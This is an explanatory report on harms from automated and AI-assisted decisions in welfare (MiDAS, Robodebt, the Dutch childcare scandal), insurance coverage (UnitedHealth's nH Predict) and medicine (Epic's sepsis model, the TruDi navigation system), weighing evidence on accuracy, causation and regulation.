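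A Michigan state review of about 22,000 automated fraud findings concluded that 93% were wrong. A later review of about 40,000 findings put the figure at 85%. It also found that 44% of the findings involving staff were wrong. Human involvement seems to have helped, but not nearly enough, and the comparison isn't exact because staff may have handled different kinds of cases. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

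MiDAS, like Robodebt, used fixed rules, but the Dutch tax authority used a learned model to check claims for childcare benefits. From 2013, the model scored applications for risk based on patterns in past cases, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The officials couldn't see why an application had scored highly, so they had little basis for questioning its selection.

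The model selected families for examination, but it didn't calculate what they owed. The largest debts came from a strict reading of the law, which could require a family to repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the childcare bill. Investigators also pursued groups of parents through their childcare agencies without using the model. This makes it hard to tell how much of the harm the model caused, though it probably made the harm worse for families without Dutch nationality than for others.

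The affair brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. The government had set aside €500 million for compensation in 2020, and the expected cost has since grown more than tenfold.

### How much of the harm came from automation

Defenders of automation have a good point when they blame Robodebt on an unlawful policy. Clerks averaging by hand would have produced the same false debts, and better software would not have fixed the rule it was applying. If Parliament had permitted averaging in 2015, the debts would have been legal but still false. The person in the worked example would still have received a bill for A$5,525 after reporting everything correctly.

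But automation greatly increased the number of people harmed. By late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that the aim was to make as many interventions in a week as the department usually made in a year. If the usual number was therefore around 20,000 a year, the department would have needed more than 21 years to reach the 433,000 people it reached with automation in a little over four.

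Automation also changed which debts were worth pursuing. A government employee might spend hours getting payslips from a recipient's former employer, which makes little sense for a debt of a few hundred dollars. Software could send the demand at almost no cost and leave the recipient to get the payslips. Much of the expected saving depended on shifting this work to recipients, so restoring the staff checks would have made the scheme much less attractive.

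Human checks would not have been complete protection, since the scheme continued even after lawyers, tribunal members and welfare recipients identified the mistake. But an employee who has to approve each debt can at least refuse or ask for more evidence, and a backlog of difficult cases would have slowed the scheme while the legal question remained open.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It asked the government to consider a common legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. It also recommended explaining automated decisions in plain language, giving people a clear way to challenge them and making the underlying rules available to outside experts. This last measure would have worked well against Robodebt, because anyone who saw the instruction to divide annual income by 26 could have spotted the problem. It would have helped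 less with the Dutch model, whose scores came from learned patterns rather than a readable rule.

Other recommendations would make tribunal defeats harder to ignore. Departments would have to tell senior officials about important decisions, and the tribunal's successor would publish important first-level decisions on welfare. These measures address the department's practice of accepting defeats in private, but they depend on officials acting on what they learn.

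Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that the reforms protect individual rights better than before but do little about the deeper causes of such failures. Publishing a tribunal decision, for example, doesn't remove the incentive to keep a scheme running once its savings are in the budget.

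## Coverage predictions at UnitedHealth

UnitedHealth Group, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, owns naviHealth, a company that manages patients' care after they leave hospital. naviHealth uses a model called nH Predict to estimate how long each patient will need that care. In a lawsuit filed in November 2023, patients and their families accuse UnitedHealth of using the model in place of doctors to refuse payment. UnitedHealth says that doctors make every decision to refuse payment and don't rely on the model.

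The patients had Medicare Advantage, a version of Medicare (the federal health insurance for older Americans) that private insurers run. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer gains when it spends less on care. But it must cover the same basic benefits as traditional Medicare.

### How a prediction can become the day payment ends

Some patients go from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or therapy. nH Predict uses the outcomes of similar past patients to estimate how long a new patient will stay, how much they will recover and what help they will need afterwards.

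UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the next steps. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to help choose a date for reviewing the case. At the review, the coordinator looks at the facility's records and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a doctor. Only the medical director can refuse more days. After a refusal, the patient receives a notice that coverage is ending.

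A good estimate helps the family arrange home care before the patient is discharged, but coverage depends on whether the patient still needs daily skilled care that in practice only a facility can provide. Suppose 100 similar patients stayed for an average of 17 days, with some going home after 10 days and others needing 30. The average can't show whether a particular patient is ready to leave on day 17. If staff treat the average as a deadline, patients who recover slowly will lose coverage too early.

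The estimate can affect the outcome even if the medical director never sees it, because it can influence when a case is reviewed. A patient reviewed on day 17 can lose coverage then, while an identical patient reviewed on day 25 keeps it for another eight days. The estimates could also become shorter over time if naviHealth updated the model with stays that ended only because payment stopped. It isn't publicly known whether this happens.

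*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient for whom an nH Predict document appears to project a stay of 16.6 days. The patient's lawyer said that naviHealth refused further coverage on day 17. The patient was probably insured by a company other than UnitedHealth, because the patient entered the facility in early June 2019 and UnitedHealth says naviHealth began working for its plans that July.

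### The rise in denials

The subcommittee obtained figures on prior authorisation, which requires the insurer to approve care before it starts. The table shows how often UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, initially refused requests for three kinds of post-acute care (care after a hospital stay). Inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide intensive therapy, and long-term acute care hospitals treat patients who remain critically ill.

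| Requests refused | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facilities | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| All three | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |

Denials for the three together rose from about 26,000 in 2020 to about 74,500 in 2022. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022, so the increase was hard to see in the public figures.

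Internal documents show that the company was automating its reviews in the same period. In early 2021 it tested a model that approved some requests automatically and set others aside for staff. Reviews became faster and denials increased. According to the minutes of one meeting, denials increased because of evidence that the original reviewers had missed. A committee tentatively approved the model and also approved a tool that pointed reviewers to relevant evidence and saved six to ten minutes per request. Neither the model nor the tool was nH Predict.

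The notes to a January 2022 presentation describe a coordinator using the nH Predict algorithm "to determine optimal" placement while the patient was still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions.

In December 2022 a working group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients were likely to appeal. The stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier. The subcommittee's staff suspected that this would correct the denials most likely to be challenged and leave other incorrect denials in place.

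The report doesn't establish that nH Predict caused the rise. Its figures count refusals to admit patients, but the lawsuit's named plaintiffs had already begun their stays, when an estimate of length matters more directly. Almost half of the additional denials between 2020 and 2022 were for admission to rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals, and UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for either.

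Other insurers' figures are also evidence against a simple link between naviHealth and higher denial rates. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, but its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities fell from 7.1% in 2019 to 6.3% in 2022. CVS denied 19.7% of requests for these facilities in 2022, more than UnitedHealthcare did. Humana may have used naviHealth differently, but hiring the company evidently didn't raise denials everywhere.

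Exactly when UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth is unclear. The company says it started in July 2019, but the subcommittee found a March 2021 document about "moving" post-acute care to naviHealth and treated 2022 as the first full year. Both could be right if naviHealth took over the work in stages.

The subcommittee's staff said the figures were troubling regardless of whether technology or human judgement had produced them. They also cited reports by the news site STAT that managers set performance goals requiring employees to follow the algorithm's recommendations closely. Such informal pressure would be hard to find in official documents, so its absence from them is weak evidence that it didn't occur.

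### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in the lawsuit because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith proceed. UnitedHealth had promised in its documents for members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, and the remaining claims depend on whether it kept that promise.

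The court therefore won't decide whether each patient was entitled to more care. UnitedHealth could win even if many denials were medically wrong, as long as its staff and doctors really made them. It could also lose over denials that a careful doctor would have agreed with.

UnitedHealth Group says its medical directors, including about 122 at naviHealth, apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It also says coordinators stopped using the tool for any part of admission reviews in May 2023. These statements are based on declarations by the defendants' witnesses and have not been tested at trial.

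In March 2026, a court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement. The company must also disclose how it evaluated and paid the relevant staff, and what savings it expected from buying naviHealth. These records could show whether employees felt pressure to follow the estimates. The court refused to make UnitedHealth disclose the source code and data, so the case may reveal how staff used nH Predict but not how accurate it was.

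The plaintiffs want compensation mainly for premiums. According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), members paid too much because they didn't get the human review they were promised. On 1 September 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from suing over prices a regulator has approved. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiffs may have to rely on another measure of their losses.

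In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request permission to sue on behalf of all affected members, and expected the case to be ready for trial around December 2027. In September the court asked both sides to propose new dates, so the trial may be later.

### What reversed appeals can prove

The lawsuit claims that the algorithm has "a 90% error rate", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*. The figure refers to appeals, and the plaintiffs say patients won about 90% of them. Most patients don't appeal, so this is not the error rate for all denials.

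Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, two patients appeal and both win. That 100% success rate is almost no evidence about the other 998 denials. The table shows the possible number of wrong denials for different numbers of appeals, assuming every appeal is decided correctly.

| Appeals per 1,000 denials | Successful appeals | Fewest wrong denials | Most wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 (0.2%) | 1,000 (100%) |
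| 100 | 90 | 90 (9%) | 990 (99%) |
| 500 | 450 | 450 (45%) | 950 (95%) |

Across all Medicare Advantage insurers, patients appealed fewer than 10% of denied requests in 2022, so a 90% success rate on appeal is compatible with almost any overall error rate. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the success rate higher than the overall error rate. But as in Robodebt, the person affected has to challenge the decision, and some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal even an obvious mistake.

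A successful appeal also doesn't show what went wrong. The facility may have sent records that the first reviewer lacked, or the medical director may have misapplied the rules. Appeals don't measure nH Predict's own error, which is the difference between the stay it predicted and the stay the patient needed.

A 2026 letter to Humana, included in the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, states that almost all of Humana's initial denials for skilled nursing facilities were overturned. The letter probably means only the denials that somebody appealed, because it then quotes government inspectors on patients having to appeal.

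Still, an insurer that loses 90% of appeals has good reason to check the denials nobody challenged. The best check would be to have independent doctors review a random sample of denials without knowing what the model predicted. If they found that 13% of 400 denials were wrong, the true share would be between about 10% and 16%, at 95% confidence.

Inspectors at the US health department reviewed requests that Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in 2019. They found that 13% met Medicare's rules, which would amount to 84,812 wrongly refused requests over the year. If the same share applied to UnitedHealthcare's post-acute denials in 2022, about 9,700 were wrong. The true figure could be well above that, because the inspectors found that post-acute care was especially prone to wrongful denials. At the 90% rate claimed in the lawsuit, it would be about 67,000.

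To test whether nH Predict caused wrongful denials, naviHealth could show coordinators its estimate in a random half of cases and compare their decisions with those in the other half. An audit of denials wouldn't reveal this. Auditors would also need to sample approvals, since an insurer can reduce wrongful denials by approving every claim.

### The losses on both sides

When an insurer refuses to pay, the patient can pay the bill, go without the care or appeal. In 2022 the average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare about $14,650, compared with about $1,907 for 30 days of home health visits. Private insurers negotiate their own prices, but the difference gives them a strong incentive to send patients home. CVS calculated that it had saved more than $660 million in 2018 by denying requests for stays in inpatient facilities.

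If an insurer sends 1,000 patients home instead of to a facility, it saves about $12.7 million at Medicare's prices. If 13% of those patients needed the facility, 130 people must either pay about $14,650 each ($1.9 million in total) or go without that care. The insurer's accounts record the saving but not the families' bills, though they would record some of the harm because the insurer usually pays if a patient has to return to hospital.

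Unnecessary care is also a loss, because it uses money and beds that other patients need and keeps people in an institution when they could recover at home. UnitedHealth points out that Congress wanted private plans to control such costs. But lower spending on care doesn't necessarily save taxpayers money. The subcommittee cites an estimate that the government spent 22% more on Medicare Advantage in 2024 than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare.

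The evidence on patients' health is mixed. In a 2023 survey by the American Medical Association, 24% of doctors said that prior authorisation had led to a serious adverse event for a patient. This figure doesn't measure how many patients were harmed, and doctors have their own reasons to dislike the process. Some studies found that Medicare Advantage patients used less post-acute care but did as well as patients in traditional Medicare, or better.

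Those studies mostly used data from 2018 or earlier, before UnitedHealthcare's denials rose. An average can also hide serious harm to a small group, such as patients sent home too early. No published study seems to have examined what happened to patients who lost coverage after an nH Predict estimate.

### Rules on algorithmic coverage decisions

Since January 2024, federal rules have allowed a Medicare Advantage insurer to refuse post-acute care in a particular setting only if the patient doesn't meet traditional Medicare's criteria for care there. A February 2024 government memo says an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will stay, but must base its decision on the individual patient's circumstances.

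The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations objected that the memo doesn't explain how to stop the prediction from influencing that decision. It recommended making insurers disclose how they use predictive technology and report denials separately for each type of care. Separate reporting would have exposed the rise at UnitedHealthcare, though regulators would still have needed audits to find out which denials were wrong.

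Several states have passed their own laws. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires that a qualified clinician, not an algorithm, decide whether to deny care on medical grounds. An Arizona law passed in 2025 and effective from July 2026 requires a medical director to review such denials personally. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so these laws mainly help people with other kinds of insurance. The laws also don't prevent a doctor from approving the algorithm's suggestion after a quick look.

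The federal government is extending prior authorisation to parts of traditional Medicare. Its WISeR pilot, which began in six states in January 2026, uses private companies and AI to review requests for selected treatments, such as skin substitutes and nerve stimulators. It doesn't cover stays in nursing facilities. Only a clinician can refuse a request, but the companies receive a share of the savings. Like Medicare Advantage insurers, they therefore have a financial reason to refuse doubtful requests.

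## The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for 42% of the US acute care market according to TechTarget, makes a model that warns hospital staff about sepsis. Researchers have tested it repeatedly, whereas nobody outside UnitedHealth seems to have published a test of nH Predict's accuracy. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan reported that Epic's model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. Epic had a revised version by 2022 that is more accurate, but most of its alerts are still false.

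Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024). Prompt antibiotics and fluids improve a patient's chances. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry et al., 2026) cites research in which each hour of delay raised mortality by 4%. But the early signs, such as a fever and a fast pulse, also occur in many patients who don't have sepsis.

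### How a score becomes an alert

Epic released the original model in 2018. It multiplies each input from the patient's record by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes.

Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. A lower threshold catches more patients with sepsis but produces more false alarms. In the magazine CAP Today, Aquino describes a hospital that used 6 in the emergency department and 8 on the wards. Doctors and nurses there saw a pop-up warning that a patient was at risk. They could then open a list of sepsis treatments to order, or answer that the symptoms didn't fit, that the patient needed further assessment, or that treatment had already begun.

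### The 2021 test at Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The table shows how many stays reached the hospital's threshold of 6. Kamran and colleagues note that the study left out stays eligible for real alerts, so an "alert" here means a score high enough to trigger one.

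| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis that it detected, was 33% (843 of 2,552). Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were correct, was 12% (843 of 6,971), so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

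When the model gave no alert, it was right 95% of the time. But sepsis was so uncommon that a doctor who assumed no patient had it would have been right 93% of the time.

All these figures depend on the threshold, so researchers also report the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

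Epic disputed the study, and much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. One of the researchers, quoted in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis but not the hour it began, so a test that uses these codes may count a high score as correct even if it came too late to help.

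A correct alert is useful only if staff haven't already started treatment. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model caught, 183 hadn't received antibiotics by three hours after sepsis began, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Only about one alert in 38 was for a patient with sepsis whose treatment was late.

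### Treatment orders as predictors

The original model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the order is evidence that a patient may have sepsis. A model that uses this evidence can predict sepsis well in a test, but its alert may add nothing to what the doctor already suspects. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

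To find out how much this mattered, Kamran and colleagues evaluated the model three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The first evaluation included every score until the patient left hospital. The second included only scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The third included only scores from before staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which may mean they suspected sepsis.

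| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before staff ordered a test or treatment that showed they suspected sepsis, the model did no better than guessing. This is a serious weakness because in 85% of sepsis cases, staff ordered one before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

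Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Early in a stay, the record contains fewer test results, so any model has less information to use. The researchers built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third tests, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Having less information could therefore account for more than half of Epic's drop.

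*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* wrongly describes the AUC of 0.87 as the model identifying high-risk patients in 87% of cases. An AUC isn't a share of cases, and the model caught 79% of cases only when the test counted scores from after sepsis had begun.

### Epic's revised model

The revised model combines many decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) say in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the revision addressed earlier criticisms, including the use of antibiotics as an input. However, Dutta and colleagues list medication among the new model's inputs, so treatment may still influence the score.

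By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

The table compares three evaluations published in 2026. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the general version at three hospitals around Boston. The other two studies tested versions retrained on local records. All the figures use the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis and include visits by people the emergency department sent home.

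| Study | Visits | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, nine hospitals | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, three hospitals | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The revised model performed better than the original, which had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84 when the four health systems ran it on the same patients. Comparing the new figures with Michigan's 0.63 from 2021 would exaggerate the gain, because the earlier study used a different definition of sepsis and different patients.

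A high AUC can also come from easy comparisons. In Dutta and colleagues' study, 68% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. A model can easily give someone with a sprained ankle a lower score than someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, where the distinction is harder, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

The revised model seems better at warning staff before they suspect sepsis. In the four health systems, its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUC before orders for cultures or antibiotics, but a drop to 0.75 before the first lactate test. That test was the first sign of suspicion in almost half of Michigan's earlier sepsis cases, so the lower figure may matter more.

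The results also depend on how researchers count scores. Most studies use one score per patient, usually the highest. Tuttle and colleagues first used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or in the whole stay for patients without sepsis. They then checked the scores hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and false alerts per correct alert rose from 6 to 24. The two studies of retrained models found higher AUCs for individual scores, between 0.75 and 0.86, though their methods were different.

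None of these studies can show how well the model finds patients whose sepsis doctors miss altogether. As the researchers applied it, Sepsis-3 counts a case only if staff ordered cultures and antibiotics. A patient with sepsis who received neither would count as healthy, and an alert for that patient would count as false.

### Alert fatigue

Hospital staff, like operators in a plant's control room, may start to ignore alerts if most of them are false. This is known as alert fatigue. Suppose 350 of 10,000 patients have sepsis, and a model catches 60% of them while wrongly flagging 6% of the others. It raises 210 correct alerts and 579 false ones, so about 27% of its alerts are correct. Kamran and colleagues cite a suggestion that 60% of alerts being correct might be a reasonable target. To reach that target without missing more cases, the model would have to wrongly flag only about 1.5% of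 patients without sepsis.

The number of alerts can also change suddenly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 patient. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

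The study didn't measure how many of these alerts were correct. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some of the alerts may have been correct. But nurses at Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020. Michigan could do so quickly because staff could still look after patients without them, whereas Knight couldn't easily tell which part of its trading system to turn off.

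At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The article attributes this partly to workload. Staff may still act on alerts they don't acknowledge, since a nurse can read an alert and check the patient without clicking to acknowledge it.

Turning the model off may not reduce alerts if the hospital goes back to older warning rules. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic says its model flagged 27% fewer patients than a common checklist based on signs such as temperature and pulse. The comparison is Epic's own, but it is right to compare the model with another screening method, because few hospitals would choose to have no sepsis screening.

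Hospitals often mute further alerts about a patient for several hours after the first. This reduces interruptions but can hide a useful warning. If a false alert at noon mutes the system until eight in the evening, staff won't see an alert at six, when the patient starts to deteriorate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53.

Another approach is to wait for stronger evidence, as the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, did by alerting staff only after a patient showed a sign of organ damage. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 hospital visits, or about 7%. Staff entered an assessment for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they assessed. Waiting delays the warning, but staff seem to have taken the alerts seriously.

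### Evidence that alerts save lives

The best-known evidence for a sepsis model comes from a study of TREWS by Roy Adams and colleagues. The system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals over two years. The researchers analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics, according to HealthDay's *Early Warning System Can Identify Sepsis Patients*. They compared patients whose alert a doctor or nurse confirmed within three hours with the rest.

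Adjusted for how sick the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group, or 18.7% lower in relative terms. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.1 points. The absolute and relative differences together imply that about 14% of patients died after a quick confirmation and nearly 18% after a slow one or none.

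But TREWS monitored both groups, so the study compares fast responses with slow ones and can't show what would have happened without the system. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that staff who responded slowly may have been overstretched, which could have made their patients' care worse in other ways. The researchers tried to adjust for such differences and described the result as an association.

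The evidence on Epic's original model is mixed. In a 2023 study at one hospital, Cull and colleagues found that mortality among patients with high scores who hadn't yet received suitable antibiotics fell from 24.3% to 15.9% after the hospital introduced the model. Dutta and colleagues warn that the study used billing codes to identify sepsis, and that staff who are looking harder for sepsis may record milder cases. If a hospital with 100 cases and 24 deaths starts recording another 50 mild cases in which nobody dies, its mortality falls from 24% to 16% even though the number of deaths hasn't changed.

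Studies of treatment speed also disagree. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes one in which patients whose doctors got the alerts received antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital. At another hospital, the researcher Burgin found that doctors ordered antibiotics after about 91 minutes for patients who scored 6 or more and 132 minutes for the rest, according to Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022). But obviously ill patients tend to get both higher scores and faster treatment. Burgin concluded that the alert itself wasn't speeding up the orders. According to The Hospitalist, a company working on sepsis diagnosis partly funded his study.

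Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides which patients get the alerts. A trial in Thailand of a different model assigned groups of patients to the alert or to ordinary care. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of patients with sepsis in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% in the ordinary care group.

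### What a missed alert costs

A missed alert makes a patient worse off only if it delays treatment, so the model did not necessarily harm all 1,709 patients without an alert at Michigan. Staff recognised sepsis in many patients without help, and a hospital with no model would have had no alert for any of them. The model could delay treatment if a nurse took the lack of an alert as a sign that a patient was safe, or if the hospital gave up a better screening method when it adopted the model.

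False alerts can also do harm. They can lead doctors to prescribe antibiotics that patients don't need, and they take up time that staff could have spent on someone sicker.

No published study seems to have measured deaths or delays that Epic's model caused in any of these ways. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues states that it wasn't designed to measure the effect on mortality. Staff never saw the scores in the studies by Dutta and colleagues and by Tuttle and colleagues, so the model couldn't help or harm patients in either study.

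By a rough calculation, the model's alerts could have prevented about 1.5 deaths at Michigan in ten months (183 × 10% × 8%). This assumes that the alerts brought treatment forward by two hours for all 183 patients whom the model caught and staff treated late, that each of these patients had a 10% risk of dying, and that each hour of delay adds 4% to that risk. Staff would have had to respond to nearly 7,000 alerts for this benefit. A model that also caught the late-treated patients among the 1,709 that this one missed might have prevented more deaths.

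An alert that comes before a patient meets the Sepsis-3 definition may still come after a careful doctor would have started treatment. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 doctors and other clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and, on average, recommended starting antibiotics seven hours before the patient met that definition. In three of the four health systems in the 2026 study, the revised model's typical alert came less than seven and a half hours before that point, and in one of them less than two hours before.

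Measuring the alerts' effect on deaths directly would take a very large trial. Treating patients with sepsis an hour sooner might cut their mortality from 10% to 9.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need about 87,000 patients with sepsis in each group. The four health systems in the 2026 study had 7,401 visits with sepsis in total. Smaller trials can measure how quickly patients receive antibiotics, which would at least show whether the alerts change what staff do.

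## AI-enabled medical devices and the TruDi surgical navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. A surgeon has less time to check this information than a doctor who gets a sepsis alert, who can examine the patient before acting. The medical device company Acclarent added machine learning to TruDi in 2021. Reports of malfunctions and injuries then rose sharply, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Two patients who had strokes after their operations are suing, but nobody has established that the AI caused any of the injuries.

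### How TruDi guides a surgeon

Surgeons can treat chronic sinusitis, a lasting inflammation of the sinuses, by inflating a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. Some sinuses lie very close to the brain and the carotid arteries that supply it with blood. The TruDi navigation system tracks the surgeon's instruments and displays their positions on a scan of the patient's head. The Asharq Al-Awsat article *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟* compares TruDi to a map app that shows drivers where they are but leaves the driving to them.

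The AI that Acclarent added identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. By that description, it doesn't determine where the instruments are.

This makes the cause of an accident hard to identify. If staff misalign the scan with the patient's head by 3 millimetres, the screen will show the instrument in the wrong place even if the AI works perfectly. If the AI labels the anatomy wrongly, the instrument's position will be correct but the surgeon may misjudge what is next to it. Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments, which sounds more like the first problem. But the people who wrote the reports may not have known which part of the system failed, and the public descriptions don't rule out that the 2021 software also changed the tracking.

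### The reports before and after 2021

TruDi had been on the market for about three years when Acclarent added the AI. In that time the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. These reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Fluid from around the brain leaked out of one patient's nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

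Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent from Johnson & Johnson in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI had caused any injury.

Integra is right that the unconfirmed reports don't prove cause. The FDA cautions that such reports often lack detail and can't establish blame on their own. The agency sometimes receives several reports about one incident, so 100 reports could describe fewer than 100 incidents.

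The number of operations is also missing. Eight reports in three years is about 2.7 a year, and 100 in roughly four years is about 25 a year, or about nine times as many. If surgeons also used TruDi in nine times as many operations after 2021, the rate of reports per operation didn't change, but if they used it in only three times as many, the rate roughly tripled. The earlier period also included 2020, when hospitals postponed many routine operations because of COVID-19.

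Publicity can change how often people report problems. Once surgeons know that a device contains AI, they may report a misleading display they would previously have blamed on poor alignment. News of a lawsuit can also prompt reports about old incidents. But the Reuters investigation can't have caused the increase in reports, because it came out after the reports Reuters counted.

None of this shows that the AI is safe. Doctors don't report every malfunction, so the true number could be much higher. A ninefold rise after a software change is also a good reason to investigate.

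### The two stroke lawsuits

Erin Ralph had sinus surgery in Fort Worth, Texas, in June 2022. Her lawsuit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon, Marc Dean, and that an injury to a carotid artery led to a blood clot and a stroke. Surgeons removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. More than a year later, she still had difficulty walking without a brace. Dean also operated on Donna Fernihough in May 2023, and she had a stroke that day after damage to one of her carotid arteries.

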